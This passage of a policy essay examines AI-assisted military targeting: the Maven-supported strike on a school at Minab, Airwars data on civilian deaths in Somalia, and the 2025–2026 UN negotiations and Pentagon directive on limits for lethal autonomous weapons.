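The target list grew because the administration wanted a large assault and the software made one easier to plan. There is no evidence that anyone lowered a threshold. The written definition of a target did not widen either, since a Guard naval facility is a military objective. The site was still labelled as one after it had changed.

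### The toll at Minab

The number of dead is still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, reports at least 168, more than 100 of them under the age of 12. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports more than 175 students and staff killed. The figures for children vary less, at around 120. Any of these counts would make it one of the worst American targeting errors in decades.

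A single bad entry among 1,000 would mean a precision of 99.9%, better than almost any weapon or army has achieved, but the list would still have led to the deaths of more than a hundred children. The real precision is unknown, and must have been lower if other entries were also wrong. The share of correct targets is a poor measure of harm when one target can be an occupied school. The number of errors also grows with the number of strikes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus in July 2026, puts the number of American strikes in Iran at 13,500, almost all supported by Maven. With one error per 1,000, a campaign of that size would include 13 or 14 mistakes.

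The Pentagon has not released its report, though lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. Also in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The White House dismissed the body behind the mission and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, the account of what went wrong inside Central Command depends on officials who may have reasons to blame the software, the schedule or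 each other.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

One strike can't show whether a targeting system generally makes war more or less dangerous for civilians. The best public attempt to find out concerns an earlier version of Maven, whose image-recognition software the American military introduced in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026 by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version The Intercept co-published. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

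| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the rest.

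The higher toll per strike is the more interesting result, because advocates of such software expect it to make strikes more accurate. But the samples are small, so a rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be chance. As Shabibi says, the data provide no sign that Maven reduced harm, but they are only weak evidence that it made individual strikes worse.

The counts are also less certain than they look, because Airwars gives minimum figures and has evidently revised them. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gives Airwars's February 2020 estimate for the whole period since 2007 as between 71 and 139 civilians killed. The US military's own count in 2020 was two. Airwars's new minimum for just four of the years since 2007 is 104. Later evidence has presumably revealed more deaths, and the increase may be uneven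 across the two periods.

### The rules changed as well

The largest problem with the comparison is that the United States loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia at nearly the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an area of "active hostilities". Until then, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, American forces could generally target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Afterwards they could kill anyone they deemed a member.

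This widened the definition of a target from people who posed a particular threat to everyone in a group, nine months before the software arrived. Oladipo (2026) writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the new rules also lowered the threshold of certainty that commanders had to meet about civilian casualties and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that the military made more use of private contractors.

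Any of this could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without Maven. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the new rules, so the comparison doesn't fully separate strict rules from loose ones. A fair test would compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't, in the same places and under the same rules. Outsiders can't run that test because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The published article contains no Pentagon response. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, a general claim that doesn't address the Somali figures.

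The early software seems to have been poor at detecting objects. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites through The Intercept, its accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. Later Pentagon data, reported by Military Times, put Maven's overall accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts.

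But better detection wouldn't necessarily have helped three men near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, about 300 metres away. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two of the men and tore off the right arm of the third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat was telling the truth, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. The commander still had to decide whether the people inside were a threat, but without Maven he would not have known they were there.

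## Limits in law and military policy

Armed forces set most of the limits described so far and could drop them just as easily. Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of targets, and the United States loosened its rules for Somalia. Limits in a treaty would be harder to drop. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that this 1980 convention has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons.

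Most of the limits under discussion either set conditions for a weapon to stop or restrict what it may engage. Very few address its objective, so a weapon could comply with nearly all of them and still score higher on that objective for each person it removed.

### Six limits in the December draft

By 18 December 2025, the United Nations expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally agreed on a draft. It recommends that states limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

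| Limit | What it helps to prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | A target class that includes bystanders | Someone may define a very broad type, such as "military-age male" |
| Duration | An endless sequence | How many people the weapon engages before time runs out |
| Area | An endless sequence, and harm to people elsewhere | What happens to everyone inside the area |
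| Number of engagements | An endless sequence | Whom the weapon engages, and how many weapons the army releases |
| No change of mission parameters by the system | A target class or mission that grows after activation | Parameters that were too broad from the start, or that a commander loosens |
| Deactivation | An endless sequence | Whether anyone notices the problem in time and can reach the weapon |

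These limits work much better together. Suppose a badly designed weapon can engage one person every 30 seconds, and there are 400 people in its area. With only the area limit, it could engage all 400. A one-hour limit would reduce that to 120, and a cap of ten engagements would reduce it to ten.

But if the army released 50 of these weapons, each with its own cap of ten, together they could engage 500 people, more than are present. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole operation. The December draft suggests this, because it treats the number of engagements as part of the operation's scale, but a government could still read the limit as applying to each weapon separately.

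The rule about mission parameters covers only changes that the system makes without human intervention, so a commander who lowered the cutoff would not violate it. The software in the earlier example of the frightened crowd would also have complied, because it changed none of its parameters even though its list of targets grew.

None of the six limits concerns what designers reward a system for. The closest provision in the draft is a separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This prohibition might well cover a weapon with a bad objective, but only if somebody had discovered what the weapon would do. Trials may not reveal that, as in the example of the forty bystanders.

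There is a decent reason for this gap. According to the draft, IHL imposes obligations on states and people, not machines, so it regulates what people do with a weapon and what effects the weapon has. But designers are also people, so a rule could require them to build in the protection of civilians as a prohibition instead of a penalty.

### What the September text lost

The December draft would also have restricted these weapons' targets to "military objects", which the ICRC interprets as objects that are military by nature. This was the draft's strongest limit on the types of target, but it no longer appeared in the draft final report that the group's chair circulated in July 2026.

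The chair next proposed wording that left out the cap on engagements, during the group's last week of talks, which began on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records several objections. Nigeria called the cap a concrete and important safeguard. Norway accepted that the phrase "scale of operation" already covered the cap but wanted the text to be specific. It said that limiting the number of engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep the weapon in line with its commander's intent. The ICRC also asked for the cap to be restored.

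The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September. In the United Nations transcript of that session, he describes the changes but does not mention restoring the cap. Losing the cap would matter because it is one of the few limits that still work when the score is wrong.

He had also removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but were willing to continue.

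The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text still describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But it no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

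The loss of predictability seems the most serious of these for a weapon with a bad objective. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later told a preparatory meeting that the text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is useful but weaker than requiring predictability, since an officer can understand that a weapon is unpredictable.

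Türkiye joined the consensus only after stating its own reading for the record. Its delegate says in the United Nations transcript of 4 September that the rule on mission parameters does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorised, including for self-protection. This seems reasonable if the weapon protects itself by dodging a missile, but much more worrying if it can fire, because it might then treat anyone who approaches it as a threat.

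### Requirements or a menu

The delegations also disagreed about whether states must adopt all of these measures. Israel called them practical tools that states may use in specific circumstances, and Canada said they were neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that phrases like "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. Norway praised the chair's compromise wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but an army could use that wording to justify leaving out a stopping rule.

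Singapore made the best argument for flexibility when it objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that in air defence, threats may arrive within seconds, and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time.

This objection is stronger against requiring live intervention than against limits that people set beforehand, since a ship's crew can easily restrict a gun to missiles within a few kilometres. A cap on engagements is harder to accept for a ship that might face a mass attack, although the crew could set it high. The ICRC allows for this. It told the group that every measure should be compulsory but that the details could vary, and pointed out that the text sets no maximum area or time. This seems the better approach, because it would still suit air defence and would make states at least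 think about what each limit should be.

### Keeping people out of the target class

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the expert group's draft as a starting point but calls for limits that go beyond existing law. It would keep the prohibition on weapons with unpredictable effects, ban weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. In 2020, the advocacy group Article 36 had called for a ban on systems that target people and on systems that could change the conditions under which they apply force.

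The proposed ban covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could be used without a significant risk of violations, for the same reasons that target profiles fail for people. It also worries that after the war police might use these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

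The restriction on objects would exclude targets that may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes, such as a bus borrowed to carry soldiers.

Together, these rules would exclude most bystanders from the target class, however badly the software scored them. They wouldn't protect people near a tank, or a tank crew trying to surrender. They also wouldn't prevent misidentifications like the Patriot's in 2003, since missiles are military by nature.

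The rules would limit an army's ability to fight. It could not use an autonomous weapon against advancing infantry, or against the pickup trucks that many armed groups drive. It could still attack them with weapons that a person aims, but those may be hard to use where jamming cuts the radio links. Armies that are already losing drones to jamming would probably be affected most.

### Verifying a target nobody has chosen yet

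Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. A crew that has picked out a particular ship must verify it before firing, but when a crew sets a weapon to search an area for enemy vehicles for the next hour, nobody has yet chosen a vehicle to verify.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and individuation (establishing which particular person or object is the target). A commander can presumably do much of this before activating the weapon, but individuation has to wait until the weapon finds something. Sari therefore argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object, and that nobody can fully meet it at activation.

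He contrasts this with the ICRC's view that operators must complete the verification before launch. On that view, they have to assess every strike the weapon might carry out, and they shouldn't activate it if they can't.

Suppose a weapon might strike forty vehicles, each with a 95% chance of being a military objective. On average, two would be civilian. If the errors were independent, the chance that all forty were military objectives would be about 13%. A user who had to answer for every possible strike in advance could hardly justify activating the weapon. On Sari's view, the duty would still apply to each vehicle as the weapon found it, so a check at activation would not be enough.

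Neither view lets a commander approve a whole list just because the top entries are correct. This restraint is useful because entries further down are less likely to be correct.

Sari's argument makes it hard to say who should do the remaining verification. If the weapon does it, it may only be checking its answer against the same sensor and profile that produced it. If a person does it, the weapon needs a working radio link and would no longer be selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention. The ICRC avoids this problem by maintaining that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, but its rule requires them to foresee a great deal.

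Governments in the expert group had a similar argument. Norway said that a decision before activation may be enough in some cases, but that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess as circumstances change. Pakistan warned that under the chair's wording, a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whatever the weapon then did. Israel objected to any suggestion that a human must make a determination for each specific use.

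### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense sets its own rules in Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which Sari's 2026 paper still cites, requires testing to show that an autonomous weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

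This stopping rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when the weapon exceeds its limits. It works only if the weapon treats silence, or an automated reply like the one GPT-6 Astra received, as a refusal.

The rule also depends heavily on what the commander intends. If the commander wants the weapon to search a whole province for a week, those are the limits. The rule sets no maximum number of engagements, so a weapon that finishes one within the time limit may start another. It also does not restrict the weapon to attacking objects. Other parts of the directive require senior officials to review many new autonomous weapons. These reviews could catch a bad target profile, but the directive is an internal policy that the department can rewrite.

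### Two more years

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Anews reports that governments instead gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

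Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The wording mattered because the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

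Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that 40 countries had called for new law by the previous review conference, in 2021, and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking negotiations. Support has grown a great deal since then, but under a consensus rule a single determined opponent can still block new law, even if 100 countries support it.

### Is existing law enough?

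Russia told the September preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Israel told the expert group that current IHL is sufficient to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities.

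In the worst case, an autonomous weapon would engage everyone present, including civilians. This would violate the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so no new treaty is needed to make it illegal. A new treaty would also do little to restrain an army that ignores law it has already accepted.

Supporters of a treaty answer that general duties leave too much to interpretation. Austria warned the same meeting of a "myriad of national approaches" and argued that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle what three years of talks had left open. The ICRC wants specific prohibitions because the expert group's text mostly restates existing law. Specific limits are also more practical, because an officer can check before a mission whether a weapon has a time limit and a cap on engagements, while a breach of a general duty may become obvious only after people have died.

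Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent. The law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when a revised CCW protocol restricted mines in 1996. Many governments thought the restrictions too weak, so they negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW and signed it in 1997. Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021 that states could do the same for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's proposed wording closely follows the mine treaty's definition. The treaty also makes a similar distinction between people and objects, banning mines that people set off but not those meant for vehicles.

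The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably also lack several of the countries most likely to use such weapons. It would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count the mines in a warehouse, but after an inspection an army could change the software that limits a drone to attacking tanks.
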